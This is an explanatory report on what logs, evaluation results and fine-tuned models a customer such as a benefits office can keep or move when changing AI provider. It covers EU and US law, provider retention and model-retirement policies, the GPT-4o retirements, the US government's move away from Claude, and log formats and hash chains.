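The European Union's Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025, sets rules for customers leaving a provider. It covers providers anywhere in the world that serve customers in the EU. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amendments that could change some of the details below. Osborne Clarke's *Changes made in the Data Act* (2025) marks them up.

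1. *Contract.* Before the customer signs, the provider must supply a written contract that lists every category of data and digital assets the customer can take. The contract must also list any categories that the provider holds back to protect trade secrets. A public register has to describe the export formats.
2. *Notice.* The customer announces that it is moving to another provider or to its own computers. The contract can't require more than two months' notice.
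3. *Transition.* The provider then has up to 30 calendar days to complete the move. It must keep the service running and give reasonable help. If 30 days is technically unfeasible, it has 14 working days from the request to say so, give its reasons and name a longer period of up to seven months. The customer can also extend the transition once, for as long as it thinks appropriate.
4. *Retrieval.* The customer gets at least another 30 days to collect its data.
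5. *Erasure.* If the switch succeeded, the provider deletes the customer's exportable data and digital assets.

If the office gave two months' notice on 1 February 2027, the transition would start on 1 April and end by 1 May, and the office could retrieve data until at least 31 May. If the provider showed that it needed the full seven months, the transition would end by 1 November, and the office could retrieve data until at least 1 December.

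The customer's right to extend the transition could be quite valuable for oversight. An office that wants to run the old and new systems side by side for six months can insist on it, as long as it keeps paying for the service. It is less clear whether the provider must also keep the same model running for those months. The provider has to continue the services under the contract, so if the contract lets it replace models at will, the office may end up comparing its new system with a different model from the one it had been using.

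Customers could lose their logs when they switch providers. The AI Act will require providers to keep logs for at least six months, but the Data Act requires erasure after a retrieval period that can be as short as 30 days. The AI Act's requirement gives way where other EU law provides otherwise, so the erasure rule might take precedence. An office that exports its claim files but forgets its logs may find out a few months later that the logs are gone. The customer and provider can avoid this by agreeing on a longer retrieval period.

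Until 12 January 2027, a provider can charge a departing customer no more than the direct cost of the switch. From that date it can't charge for switching at all, which resembles the free certified export in US health care. Switching charges don't include ordinary service fees, extra help that the customer orders at an agreed price, or penalties for ending a fixed-term contract early. An office that leaves in the first year of a three-year contract could therefore export its data for free but still owe a large penalty. If it uses two providers in parallel over the long term, each can keep charging for data transfers at cost.

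The old provider only has to export the data in a machine-readable format. The customer and the new provider are responsible for loading it into the new system, much as in the case of hospitals, though the new provider has a duty to cooperate in good faith.

### Does a hosted model count as a cloud service?

The Data Act probably covers hosted AI models, though its central definition doesn't settle the question and a court could disagree. The Act defines a "data processing service" as one that gives customers on-demand network access to a shared pool of computing resources that can grow or shrink with their needs. Hosted models seem to fit, since customers send requests over the internet to chips they share. The law also covers software as a service, which weakens the objection a provider might make that it sells answers rather than computing resources. A company that rents payroll software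 is, in much the same sense, buying payslips rather than computing power. DLA Piper (2025), a law firm, concludes that most providers of cloud software, platforms and infrastructure have to comply.

Two exceptions might still exclude them. One is that the switching rules don't apply to test versions that a provider offers for a limited time. An office that ran a six-month pilot on a preview model would have no right under these rules to the pilot's records, which may be the only evidence of why it bought the system.

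The other carve-out is for services built mainly for a single customer. It probably doesn't cover a model fine-tuned on the office's own cases, though a provider could argue that such a model is custom-built. The carve-out requires that most of the main features be custom-built and that the provider not offer the service at broad commercial scale through its catalogue. Fine-tuning is usually a catalogue product, and the base model, interface and training software are the same for every customer. A system that a contractor built from scratch for the office would be more likely to qualify.

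A custom-built service is exempt from only some of the rules, mainly the limits on fees and the duties on technical compatibility. Its customers can still give notice, leave and take their exportable data with them, but the export might be expensive.

### Logs and test results under the Data Act

Exportable data covers the service's input and output data, including metadata, that the customer's use directly or indirectly generated or "cogenerated". It excludes anything protected by the intellectual property rights or trade secrets of a provider or third party.

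For one of the office's claims, the input is the claim file and the instructions to the model, and the output is the score and the reason. The time of the request and the model version are metadata. All of this looks exportable and is most of what the office needs to reconstruct a decision. The provider's log may also contain the results of hidden safety filters, for example, or a record of which internal model handled the request. The provider has a decent case for refusing to export this extra information if it reveals how the service works or could help attackers.

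The Data Act's trade-secret exemption can't impede or delay the switching process, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff. But an office can switch without its old logs, because the new system can screen claims even if nobody can explain last year's decisions. A provider that withholds part of a log has therefore probably not impeded the switch, even if it has made an appeal impossible to check. The condition is meant to protect competition between providers, and any benefit to oversight is incidental.

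The advance list in the contract may help more, because the office can see before signing that the provider plans to withhold, say, "system telemetry", and can object or go elsewhere. After signing, the office has fewer ways to challenge what the provider withholds. For data from connected products such as cars and machinery, the same regulation requires a company that withholds trade secrets to give written reasons and notify an authority, but the switching rules have no such requirement.

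Whether the office can export test results depends on who ran the test. If the office ran 1,000 test claims through the provider's evaluation tool, the claims are input and the scores are output, so it should be able to export both. Results from the provider's own tests of the model fall outside the definition because they didn't come from the office's use of the service.

The Data Act also gives no right to a record that doesn't exist. If the provider deletes its logs after 30 days, an office that leaves after three years can export only the last 30 days of logs.

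### The fine-tuned model under the Data Act

The office can take its training examples because they are input data. The weights are harder to take because both of the two ways to get them have problems.

The office could argue that the weights are exportable data because its examples and the provider's training software "cogenerated" them. That argument has some merit, but a full set of weights also contains the base model, which the provider will treat as its most valuable trade secret. The office has a stronger case for an adapter, which holds only what the fine-tuning changed, though the provider could reply that even an adapter reveals something about the base model's structure. The text doesn't settle the matter, and the office couldn't use the adapter anyway without access to a matching base model.

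The office could instead call the model a digital asset, meaning something digital that the customer has a right to use "independently from the contractual relationship" with the provider it is leaving. The office's right to use a hosted proprietary model normally comes from that contract, so the model fails the test. The answer may be different if the base model's weights are openly available, because the office can then use the base model under its public licence whoever hosts it. This gives the office a much better claim to the fine-tuned version. Under a further clause, providers need not hand over digital assets that are trade secrets or protected by intellectual property rights. A host would struggle to use this clause to withhold weights that anybody can download, though it might still claim rights in its own training methods.

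The Data Act's concept of "functional equivalence" comes close to what the office wants. It means that, after a switch, the new service delivers a materially comparable outcome in response to the same input. For the office, that would mean a new model that treats claims much as the old one did. But only providers of basic infrastructure, such as rented servers, have a duty to help achieve this. The office would benefit from that duty if it ran its own open model on rented servers, where it would already have the weights. If it used a hosted model, it would lack the weights and need the help, but the provider would have to provide only open interfaces and an export of the office's data.

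### Guidance and laws in the United States

US federal agencies have instructions to avoid depending on one AI vendor. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees agency spending, first issued them in *M-24-18* (2024). In April 2025, under the next administration, OMB replaced that memorandum with M-25-22, *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, but kept the aim. The new memorandum tells agencies to consider data portability and long-term interoperability when they choose a vendor. No later memorandum appears to have replaced it.

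OMB memorandum M-25-22 gave agencies 270 days, until late December 2025, to update their purchasing policies. Their contracts should protect against lock-in and include terms on rights to government data, outputs and "derived models", according to *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* on JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' commentary. A model fine-tuned on an agency's data would presumably be a derived model. Another JD Supra article adds that the memorandum recommends provisions on knowledge transfer and on "data and model portability". PilieroMazza's *OMB Issues Memoranda on Use and Acquisition of AI by Federal Agencies* mentions guidelines on access to government data and how long a vendor keeps it.

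M-25-22 goes further than the EU laws on fine-tuned models because it treats the model as something a customer might own and move. It is weaker in that it instructs only federal agencies, so a vendor owes only what its contract with the agency requires. A right to a derived model may also be of little use if the contract doesn't specify the form in which the vendor must deliver it. M-25-22 doesn't apply to private companies or state governments, and benefits offices in the United States are often state agencies.

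The state laws on frontier AI aim instead to reduce the risk of catastrophes involving the most powerful models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. If they redact anything, they must keep the full version for five years. New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature first passed in 2025 would have required developers to keep, while a model was in use and for five years afterwards, enough detail about their tests for outsiders to repeat them. New York seems to have dropped this unusually good rule for evaluation results when it brought the Act closer to California's. Neither law gives a customer a right to its own logs, its test results or its fine-tuned model.

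### What the laws cover

The table shows what each law does for a customer that changes provider. A cell says "Nothing" where the law does nothing for that customer, and "open to dispute" where the law's text supports more than one answer.

| Law | Logs | Evaluation results | Fine-tuned models | Duty to transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027) | Whoever controls them keeps them for at least six months | Provider keeps its documentation for ten years, for authorities | Nothing specific to changing provider | Nothing for an ordinary change of provider; limited help for a customer that becomes the "provider" |
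| EU Data Act (since September 2025) | Inputs, outputs and metadata probably covered; the provider's internal entries open to dispute | Customer's own tests probably covered; nothing on the provider's tests | Training examples covered; weights open to dispute, and unlikely for a proprietary base model | Yes, for exportable data and digital assets |
| US memorandum M-25-22 (since April 2025) | Government data and outputs, through the contract | Performance testing, through the contract | Rights and portability, through the contract | Only if the contract includes one |
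| California frontier AI law (since January 2026) | Nothing | Developer's published reports; unredacted versions kept for five years | Nothing | Nothing |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Nothing | Probably much as in California | Nothing | Nothing |

The two EU laws work better together than alone. From December 2027, the AI Act should ensure that a log of the office's decisions exists for at least six months, and the Data Act should let the office take most of it away without a switching fee. If the office exports its logs regularly instead of waiting until it leaves, it can build up a long record. This depends on hosted models counting as cloud services, as does the whole second row of the table.

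The combination works less well when the office hasn't chosen to leave its provider. The switching process starts when the customer gives notice. Retiring one model while keeping the service going doesn't start that process, and the Data Act doesn't oblige the provider to preserve the old model for anyone who later wants to rerun a decision.

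## What provider contracts allow and what happened in actual changes

Where the law gives a departing customer no rights, what it can take depends on its contract and on how it set up the service. Standard terms usually let it keep its own prompts and the model's answers, but not a fine-tuned model. Published accounts of organisations that had to change provider describe deadlines and disruption but hardly mention the records needed for oversight.

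### How long the logs last

By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days. These can contain prompts, answers and the outputs of classifiers (programs that look for misuse). Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives the same limit for requests sent through the company's programming interface, but Anthropic keeps anything its classifiers flag for much longer. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, can send a complete log to the customer's own storage, but only if the customer turns this on.

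| Record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|
| OpenAI: abuse-monitoring logs | Up to 30 days |
| OpenAI: tests and fine-tuning data | Until the customer deletes them |
| Anthropic: ordinary prompts and answers | Up to 30 days |
| Anthropic: flagged prompts and answers | Up to 2 years |
| Anthropic: classifier scores for flagged content | Up to 7 years |
| AWS: full log of requests and answers | No log by default; once on, until the customer deletes the logging set-up |

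A benefits office that relied on a 30-day default would lose its logs before most claimants had appealed. Thirty days is also well short of the six months that the EU's AI Act will require for high-risk systems. But short retention protects claimants' privacy, and some customers negotiate for no retention. Anthropic now restricts that option for its most capable models. According to its *Covered Models*, it keeps prompts and answers from these models for at least 30 days by default, because some misuse can be seen only across many requests.

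The office can solve most of this problem itself, because its own software sends every prompt and receives every answer. It can save both, along with the time and the model version, but not information it never receives, such as a classifier's result for a claim file.

An office also has to save the right log. OpenAI's audit logs cover administrative events, such as a new user or a changed access key, and not prompts or answers, according to its *Admin and audit logs API for the API Platform*. An office that exported all of them could still be unable to explain any decision. OpenAI's separate compliance logs for enterprise customers last only 30 days, and OpenAI tells customers who need them for longer to download them continuously. On AWS, customers choose whether to retain prompts and answers separately for each region, according to AWS's *Data retention*, so a customer that moves its work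 to another region has to choose again.

Also, the company that made the model may not hold the data. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists two arrangements, Amazon Bedrock and a version that Google manages, in which the cloud company, not Anthropic, processes the customer's data. An office that uses Claude, Anthropic's model, through Bedrock would have to ask Amazon for any stored logs. Anthropic has begun to offer some customers a way to keep safety-monitoring data in cloud storage they control. Providers can evidently run safety checks without holding all the records themselves, but the customer may not be able to read what it stores.

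### Fine-tuned models stay with the host

Microsoft states that customers can't download a model they have fine-tuned for its serverless service, where Microsoft runs the model and customers only send requests. It describes the model as "available exclusively for your use", which means other customers can't use it, but the owner of the training data still can't take it elsewhere. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* treat the training examples as the customer's content but grant no right to the resulting weights. The other large hosts don't appear to offer downloads of fine-tuned proprietary models either.

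A fine-tuned model therefore lasts as long as its host chooses to run it, and policies differ. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with their base model. Microsoft retires them on a separate, later date. For models launched on Amazon's Bedrock service since 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle* lets existing fine-tuned versions run through the notice period.

| Host | Usual notice before a model retires | Fine-tuned versions |
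|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months, 3 months for specialised models, as little as 2 weeks for previews | Stop with the base model |
| Microsoft | Date set at launch, 18 months ahead; reminder at least 60 days before | Stop on a separate, later date |
| AWS | 6 months for most models, 45 days for others | Run during the notice period |

Google's customers have had trouble finding out when their systems would stop working, and two of them asked on a public forum. One had tuned a Gemini model and saw that it would expire on the same day as the base model. *Will discontinuation of Gemini 2.0 flash expire tuned model* asked whether customers would have to pay for training again after every retirement. The other customer's post, *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, pointed out that one Google page gave a retirement date of 20 October 2026 and another gave none.

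Under an AWS rule, a customer may lose access to an old model during the notice period after 15 days without using it. If an office keeps the model only for appeals and no claimant appeals for three weeks, it could lose the ability to rerun a decision months before the official end date. Sending the model one test claim a week should prevent this, if the office knows about the rule.

Some customers may be able to pay to keep using a model after it is retired. OpenAI invites developers to ask its sales team about dedicated capacity, and AWS allows for private arrangements between a customer and the model's maker. Neither publishes a price. For a proprietary model, such an arrangement may be the only way to rerun an old decision after retirement.

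### Using the old answers

The office could also send its past claims and the old model's scores to a new provider, and have a new model trained on them to score claims the same way.

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* give the customer ownership of the outputs but prohibit using the service to train competing AI models. OpenAI's current agreement also bans using outputs to develop models that compete with its products, apart from a "Permitted Exception". In OpenAI's *Business terms* (2023), the exception covered models such as classifiers, which sort things into categories.

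The office would have had a good case under the 2023 wording, because a tool that sorts claims into quick approval and closer inspection is a classifier. It could also argue that a tool it uses only for its own claims doesn't compete with anyone. But a cautious lawyer would want written permission, because the new model would replace a service the office used to buy from OpenAI and might be a rival's general model with some further training.

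The office avoids the question if it trains the new model on its caseworkers' decisions, which did not come from the old provider. It can still use the old model's answers to check the new one, because the clauses concern building models and this check only compares two sets of scores.

### What lawyers ask for when the model can't move

Morgan Lewis' *Building Exit Rights and Portability into AI Deals*, a law firm's advice to corporate customers, accepts that a customer often can't take the model and lists substitutes to write into the contract:

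- the training and fine-tuning data that the customer owns or supplied
- the prompts and system instructions
- the test cases and the test results
- the logs relevant to performance and compliance
- documentation of workflows, safeguards and settings

The benefits office could use these records to reconstruct past decisions and compare the two systems, but rerunning an old decision with one fact changed would require the old model to keep running for a while. Morgan Lewis also recommends that service continue for a period after the contract ends, at rates agreed in advance, though mainly to prevent disruption to the business.

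The firm suggests that customers ask what they would need to switch within 90 to 180 days. Standard terms can allow much less time. Anthropic can end its standard contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, or immediately if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits the service. The customer then loses access, and because the termination clause sets no period for retrieving data, it may lose anything it hasn't already copied. The contract excludes liability for lost data and limits most other claims to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months.

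Morgan Lewis points out that customers have the most leverage before they sign. A large bank can use that leverage, but a small office that accepts the standard terms online probably can't. Nobody seems to have measured how often providers agree to the clauses on Morgan Lewis's list.

### GPT-4o retires five times

OpenAI's GPT-4o is probably the best-documented retirement, partly because so many people used it. It had no single end date.

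| Date | Where | What ends |
|---|---|---|
| 13 February 2026 | ChatGPT | Users can no longer select the model |
| 31 March 2026 | Microsoft, standard service | Two versions from 2024; GPT-5.1 replaces them automatically |
| 1 October 2026 | Microsoft | The last 2024 version |
| 14 January 2027 | OpenAI's programming interface | The remaining base versions and the fine-tuned versions |
| 1 October 2027 | Microsoft | Fine-tuned versions |

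OpenAI had already withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT once and then restored it, according to eWeek's *OpenAI to Retire GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and o4-Mini in ChatGPT*. The company announced the January shutdown on 14 October 2026, giving three months' notice. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models unless safety or compliance requires less. It didn't explain why the notice was shorter.

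The timing was worse for customers with fine-tuned models. A GPT-4o model fine-tuned just before OpenAI stops accepting training jobs on 6 January 2027 would run for little more than a week.

Microsoft will run fine-tuned GPT-4o models for more than eight months longer, but few of OpenAI's customers could have benefited. davevoutila's *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, set 31 March 2026 as the deadline for new customers to start fine-tuning the model there. On 7 May, five weeks after that deadline, OpenAI announced the end of its own fine-tuning service, so customers who only then began looking for a new host were too late.

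In April 2026, a reply on OpenAI's developer forum, reposted as *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), explained that the customer could not fine-tune the recommended substitute for another retiring model and could switch to it only as a general model. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one developer asked whether the money spent on training had been wasted. In *With gpt-4o being deprecated*, a developer shared a list of shutdown dates. OpenAI hadn't specified an end date for fine-tuned versions of two older models, so the list assumed they would run for five extra years.

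The automatic replacement on Microsoft's service creates a different risk for oversight. A customer whose deployment switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 could keep sending requests as before and still get answers. If nobody recorded the switch, a weekly chart of the office's decisions would combine two models' results in one line. Customers can turn off automatic upgrades, but the deployment then stops working when the model retires, which is more disruptive but does get noticed.

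Customers could have tested GPT-5.1 before the upgrade, but doing so was a little awkward because the model wasn't available on Microsoft's Standard deployment type until the upgrade put it there, in eight regions. Microsoft's policy is to offer a replacement on another deployment type about 90 days before it retires a model, so a careful customer could have compared the two models there. No customer seems to have published such a comparison for decisions like the office's.

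### When the platform that holds the tests closes

OpenAI's closure of its Evals platform is the closest thing to a documented case about oversight records. OpenAI's policy was to keep test data until the customer deleted it. That policy covered how long OpenAI stored the data but did not promise customers access to it. For a video-generation tool that it closed in September 2026, OpenAI warned explicitly that the old retention periods "do not promise download access after shutdown".

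In its migration guide, OpenAI (2026) tells customers to recreate their tests by hand in Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool. They copy over the prompts, test cases and scoring rules, then run everything again. The new run is separate from the old results, and OpenAI warns that some scores may differ. An office whose score fell from 94% to 91% after the move would first have to find out whether the model or the scoring had changed.

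At least one customer had trouble exporting their tests. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, cboisen complained that an earlier version of the guide mentioned a button for exporting a test in a form that Promptfoo could run, but the button wasn't there. The available export produced a file of results. Another participant explained that this file is useful for comparing past runs but doesn't contain enough to run the test again. This is one customer's experience, and OpenAI did give nearly six months' notice.

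An export function can also fail shortly before a deadline. Two days before a video model retired, Hughes (2026) reported to Microsoft in *Azure OpenAI Sora (model sora v2025-05-02) retiring Feb 28, 2026* that requests to download its videos were returning "not found" errors. This case involved videos, but a customer exporting oversight logs would have just as little time if the export failed that late.

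### The US government's move away from Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to "immediately cease all use" of Anthropic's technology, according to Defense One's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026). Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Ma (2026) reported the same day, in *Trump orders U.S. government to stop using Anthropic*, that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth was also designating the company a supply-chain risk.

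The order included a six-month phase-out, but accounts differ on who could use it. PBS's *Trump orders federal agencies to stop using Anthropic tech* reported that most agencies had to stop at once, and that the Pentagon got six months because Claude was already part of military platforms. Taft's *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, a law firm's note to contractors, said the six months applied to existing deployments in general. It also quoted Hegseth's directive that military contractors could not conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". An agency or contractor that thought it had to stop at once had little chance to export records and no chance to run the old and new systems side by side.

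Estimates of how long the Pentagon would need to replace Claude varied widely. In March, officials told reporters that it would take more than a month, according to heise online's *Pentagon begins replacing Anthropic, OpenAI AI services ready*. Capacity's *Replacing Claude could take 18 months, Pentagon users warn* (2026) reported a much longer estimate from users. Parameter, a secondary source, estimated 12 to 18 months, including the time to certify new systems, and reported that some departments were deliberately going slowly in the hope of a settlement. These were all forecasts from the first weeks, and both groups had reasons to skew them, since officials wanted the move to sound easy and many users preferred to keep Claude.

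Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* predicted that retraining staff would take much longer than removing the software. Hospitals had similar trouble with new record software.

None of these accounts covers what happened to the logs, the test results or the instructions that staff had written for Claude. Some of that omission is understandable, since much of the work was classified. But the Pentagon was changing models while using Claude in military operations in Iran, and investigators might later need to know what answers Claude had given.

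An agency's access to its Claude logs may have depended on how it bought the model. If it used Claude through Amazon's cloud and had switched on logging, the logs would be in its own storage, and it could still read them under a ban on dealing with Anthropic. An agency that bought directly from Anthropic and kept no copies would have needed Anthropic's help to get them, despite orders to stop using the company.

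### Insolvency and free choice

Nobody appears to have published a detailed account of what happened to customers' oversight records when an AI provider became insolvent. The 2025 collapse of Builder.ai, a London company that sold AI-assisted app development, is an imperfect comparison because its customers mainly bought finished apps rather than access to a fine-tuned model. A customer of an insolvent provider can count only on the records it has already copied.

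Few customers who switched providers by choice have published descriptions of the change, either. In a forum thread about the end of OpenAI's stored prompts, *Deprecation notice*, one developer advised another to estimate the work of moving to Google's Gemini before deciding. The move would require new software libraries, a different way for the model to call outside functions, and rewritten prompts. The developer thought this would be more work than staying with OpenAI and moving the prompts into the customer's own code. The advice is useful for estimating the work of switching, but it doesn't cover checking past decisions.

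### What a useful case report would contain

The missing evidence wouldn't be very hard to collect. Before changing provider, an organisation could list its logs, tests, version histories and incident reports and note who held each one. After the move, it could record which arrived and which staff could still read. It should also record what the old provider refused or charged for.

Testing whether the records are good enough is harder. The benefits office could draw 200 past claims at random and ask someone who wasn't involved to reconstruct each decision from the exported records alone. Even if all 200 reconstructions succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as about 1.5%. (As a rule of thumb, three divided by the sample size gives the upper limit at 95% confidence.) For an office with 40,000 claims a year, that is up to about 600 decisions that couldn't be reconstructed from the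 records, so the report should give the sample size as well as the result.

The report should then run both systems on the same test claims and count how many claimants would get a different outcome, with separate counts for groups such as disabled claimants. Finally, it should give the dates of the last weekly check on the old system and the first weekly check on the new system that measured the same thing. Other offices would learn more about the risk to oversight from a nine-week gap between those dates than from any estimate of how long it took to replace the software.

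## Moving logs and evaluation results to another provider

An organisation may get every file from its old provider and still be unable to check anything with them. The log may lack the one entry that explains a decision, or the new provider's software may misread the log. Test scores have a different problem, because they describe a model that the organisation no longer uses.

### What a log has to contain

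To reconstruct a past decision, the benefits office needs everything in this table, some of which exists only on the provider's computers.

| What to record | Example from one claim | Who can record it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The claim file and the instructions to the model | The office |
| Output | A score of 0.71 and a short reason | The office |
| Model version | Version 7 of the office's fine-tuned model | The office, if the provider reports the version |
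| Settings | Temperature, which controls how much answers vary at random | The office for settings it chooses, the provider for its own defaults |
| Tool calls | A lookup in the tax register | Whoever runs the tool |
| Retrieved documents | The page of benefit rules that the model received | Whoever runs the search |
| Filter actions | A filter hides part of the claim file | The provider, unless it reports them |
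| Hidden reasoning | Working text that the model produces before its answer | The provider |
| Human overrides | A caseworker approves the claim despite the score | The office |

The office should save the text of retrieved documents, not just links to them. If the benefit rules changed in June, a link saved in March now leads to the new rules instead of the ones the model received.

The office can save the model version that the provider reports with each answer, but it can't check that this version produced the answer.

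Hidden reasoning is the hardest item to get, since providers often give customers only a summary of it, or nothing. Providers can choose to share it. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw reasoning. Without this text, the office can still show what the model received, what it returned and what the caseworker did. If a claimant asked why the score was high, the office would have less evidence to answer with, though a model's written reasoning isn't always a reliable explanation.

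### Shared formats for logs

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that defines common names for software monitoring data, probably has the best-developed shared format for AI logs. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* list the fields for a single call to a model. Only the kind of operation and the provider's name are required in every case. Software must also record which model the customer requested, if available, but recording the version that produced the response is only recommended.

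The prompt, the answer and the instructions are optional in OpenTelemetry's format, and software records them only if the customer opts in. A log can therefore follow the format and contain neither the claim file nor the score. An office that expects appeals has to turn these fields on from the first day. OpenTelemetry warns that they may contain sensitive information, so the office also has to protect the log as carefully as the claim files.

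A log may also name OpenAI as the provider when another company's model gave the answer, because many companies let customers reach their models through software written for OpenAI's interface. OpenTelemetry suggests checking the model names and the server's address as well.

The OpenTelemetry format is still changing. According to a history by the database company Greptime (2026), version 1.37 replaced the field for the provider's name, version 1.38 added a way to record evaluations, and version 1.40 added a way to record document retrieval. Version 1.41 added a count of reasoning tokens (words and word fragments), which shows the length of a model's hidden reasoning but not its content. Wang (2026) reported in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved this work to a separate repository in June 2026 and had not officially released anything from it by 21 August.

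Systems built on version 1.36 or earlier are supposed to keep using the old field names unless the customer changes a setting. This keeps existing charts working but causes problems when a customer changes provider. If the office's old system stored the provider's name under `gen_ai.system` and the new one uses `gen_ai.provider.name`, a search on the new field will find none of the old claims, even though both systems follow OpenTelemetry.

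A formal international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is also forthcoming. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)* describes it as containing common capabilities, requirements and an information model for logging events. An information model defines the kinds of event a log covers and how they relate. Two products could use the same information model and still be unable to import each other's log files.

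*Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that ISO/IEC 24970 had reached its final draft and that a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was at the earlier enquiry stage. iTeh Standards' *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* lists 14 June 2027 as the publication date for the European version. If it is published on that date, providers will have less than six months to adapt their logs to the finished text before the AI Act's logging duties for systems like the office's start on 2 December 2027.

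### One claim in two formats

Converting a log entry from one format to another can change what it appears to show. In this example, the office's old system used a software kit from Vercel, a web-hosting company, and the kit had its own names for the prompt and the answer. *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, a post on Vercel's forum, lists those names next to OpenTelemetry's. The claim and the other entries in the first column are invented.

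| Entry in the old log | OpenTelemetry field | After conversion |
|---|---|---|
| `ai.prompt.messages`: the instructions and the claim file, in one long string | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Kept, if the converter splits the string correctly |
| `ai.response.text`: "0.71, bank account number missing" | `gen_ai.output.messages` | Kept as text |
| Model: claims-screener, version 7 | `gen_ai.response.model` | Kept |
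| Temperature: 0 | `gen_ai.request.temperature` | Kept |
| Threshold for closer inspection: 0.6 | None | Lost |
| Filter: hid the bank account number from the model | None | Lost |
| Caseworker: approved the claim the same day | None | Lost |

The provider's privacy filter removed the bank account number from the claim file before the model received it, so the model correctly flagged the number as missing. Anyone who reads the converted entry, however, will see a file that contains the number and will probably conclude that the model made a mistake. The reader also can't tell that the score was above the threshold or that the claimant got the money without delay.

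A careful converter can keep the last three entries by adding its own fields. However, the new provider's software won't be able to interpret these fields and will leave them out of searches and charts until somebody sets them up. This is the same problem as the glucose result without its unit, so the office should export a written description of its fields with the log.

According to the Vercel post, outside monitoring tools couldn't extract prompts and answers without a custom adapter for each case. OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) says that connecting each new AI framework to the shared format takes substantial engineering time. The project has been testing whether a team of AI agents can do much of this work. The agents inspect a framework, propose a plan and write the code. A program called Weaver checks the resulting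 data against the conventions, and engineers review the plan and the code. If this works well, conversion could become cheap enough for a small office. But Weaver's check can't detect that the filter entry has been lost, because the conventions for a model call have no field for it.

### How a chain of hashes reveals changes

A claimant who loses an appeal might ask how anyone knows the provider didn't edit the log afterwards. A hash chain can provide part of the answer. A hash is a short code that a program calculates from text. The same text always gives the same code, and even a small change to the text gives a different one.

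1. The logging software calculates the hash of the first entry.
2. It joins that hash to the second entry and calculates the hash of the two together. It does the same for each later entry, so the latest hash depends on every entry before it and on their order.
3. At the end of each day, the provider sends the latest hash to the office, which stores it where the provider can't change it.
4. When somebody questions the log, an auditor recalculates the whole chain from the entries and compares the results with the stored hashes. The first day that doesn't match is the day of the earliest altered entry.

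A toy version shows why this works. Suppose three entries contain the scores 71, 38 and 64. Each new hash is the remainder after dividing by 97 the sum of the score and 10 times the previous hash, starting from zero. The three hashes are 71, 69 and 75. If somebody later changes only the first score, to 51, the hashes become 51, 63 and 15. The office stored 75, so it can see that something has changed.

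With only 97 possible hashes, a cheat could easily find a false set of scores that also produces the hash 75. SHA-256, a hash function widely used in practice, has about 10⁷⁷ possible hashes, and nobody has publicly shown a practical way to find two texts with the same hash.

The third step is essential because a provider that keeps both the log and the only copy of the hashes can change an entry, recalculate every later hash and hand over a chain that looks valid.

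Even a valid hash chain can't reveal that an entry was never made. If the software failed to log a claim, the chain runs from the claim before it to the claim after it, and every hash matches. The chain also can't show that an entry was true when the software wrote it. The office can look for missing entries by comparing its own count with the provider's log. If its records show that it sent 770 claims in a week and the log holds 768, two are missing. This works only for events the office can count itself, such as requests, and not for the actions of a hidden filter.

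Converting the log's entries to a new format during the move changes their text, so none of the old hashes will match the converted copy. The office has to keep the original file as evidence and use the copy for everyday work. Privacy law may also require the office to delete a claimant's data, which would break an ordinary hash chain. The usual solution is to build the chain from each entry's hash instead of the entry. The office can then delete the entry and keep its hash, and an auditor can still check the rest.

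### Why the old score stays behind

Evaluation results are easy to copy, but a copied score is of little use with a new model. If the old model, with its instructions, settings and filters, screened 94% of test claims correctly, that is no reason to expect 94%, or any other particular score, from the replacement.

The office can reuse the material that produced the score: the test claims with their correct answers, the rules for marking an answer right or wrong, and the old system's answer to each claim, which serves as the baseline. It can then give the new system the same test.

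Some scoring rules need adjusting for a new provider's system. The office counts an answer as correct if the score falls on the right side of 0.6, but the new system's scores may mean something else, so the office has to choose a new threshold. It should choose the threshold on one set of claims and test it on another, or the result will look better than it is. If the office used a second AI model to judge whether the written reasons were adequate, that model may be retired too. People would then need to grade a sample of the old and new reasons side by side, because a replacement model might be stricter.

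The office also has to keep the test claims out of the examples it uses to train the replacement. A model that has already seen the answers can score well without being any good at new claims. (The next section deals with retesting after fine-tuning.)

### The setup can change the score more than the model does

*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) collected results from thousands of published tests and found large differences between setups. One example is CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether an AI agent can reproduce the results of published research. The table gives the scores of two Anthropic models with two scaffolds, the software around a model that gives it tools and organises its work.

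| Model | With the Claude Code scaffold | With the CORE-Agent scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 42.2% | 51.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 77.8% | 42.2% |

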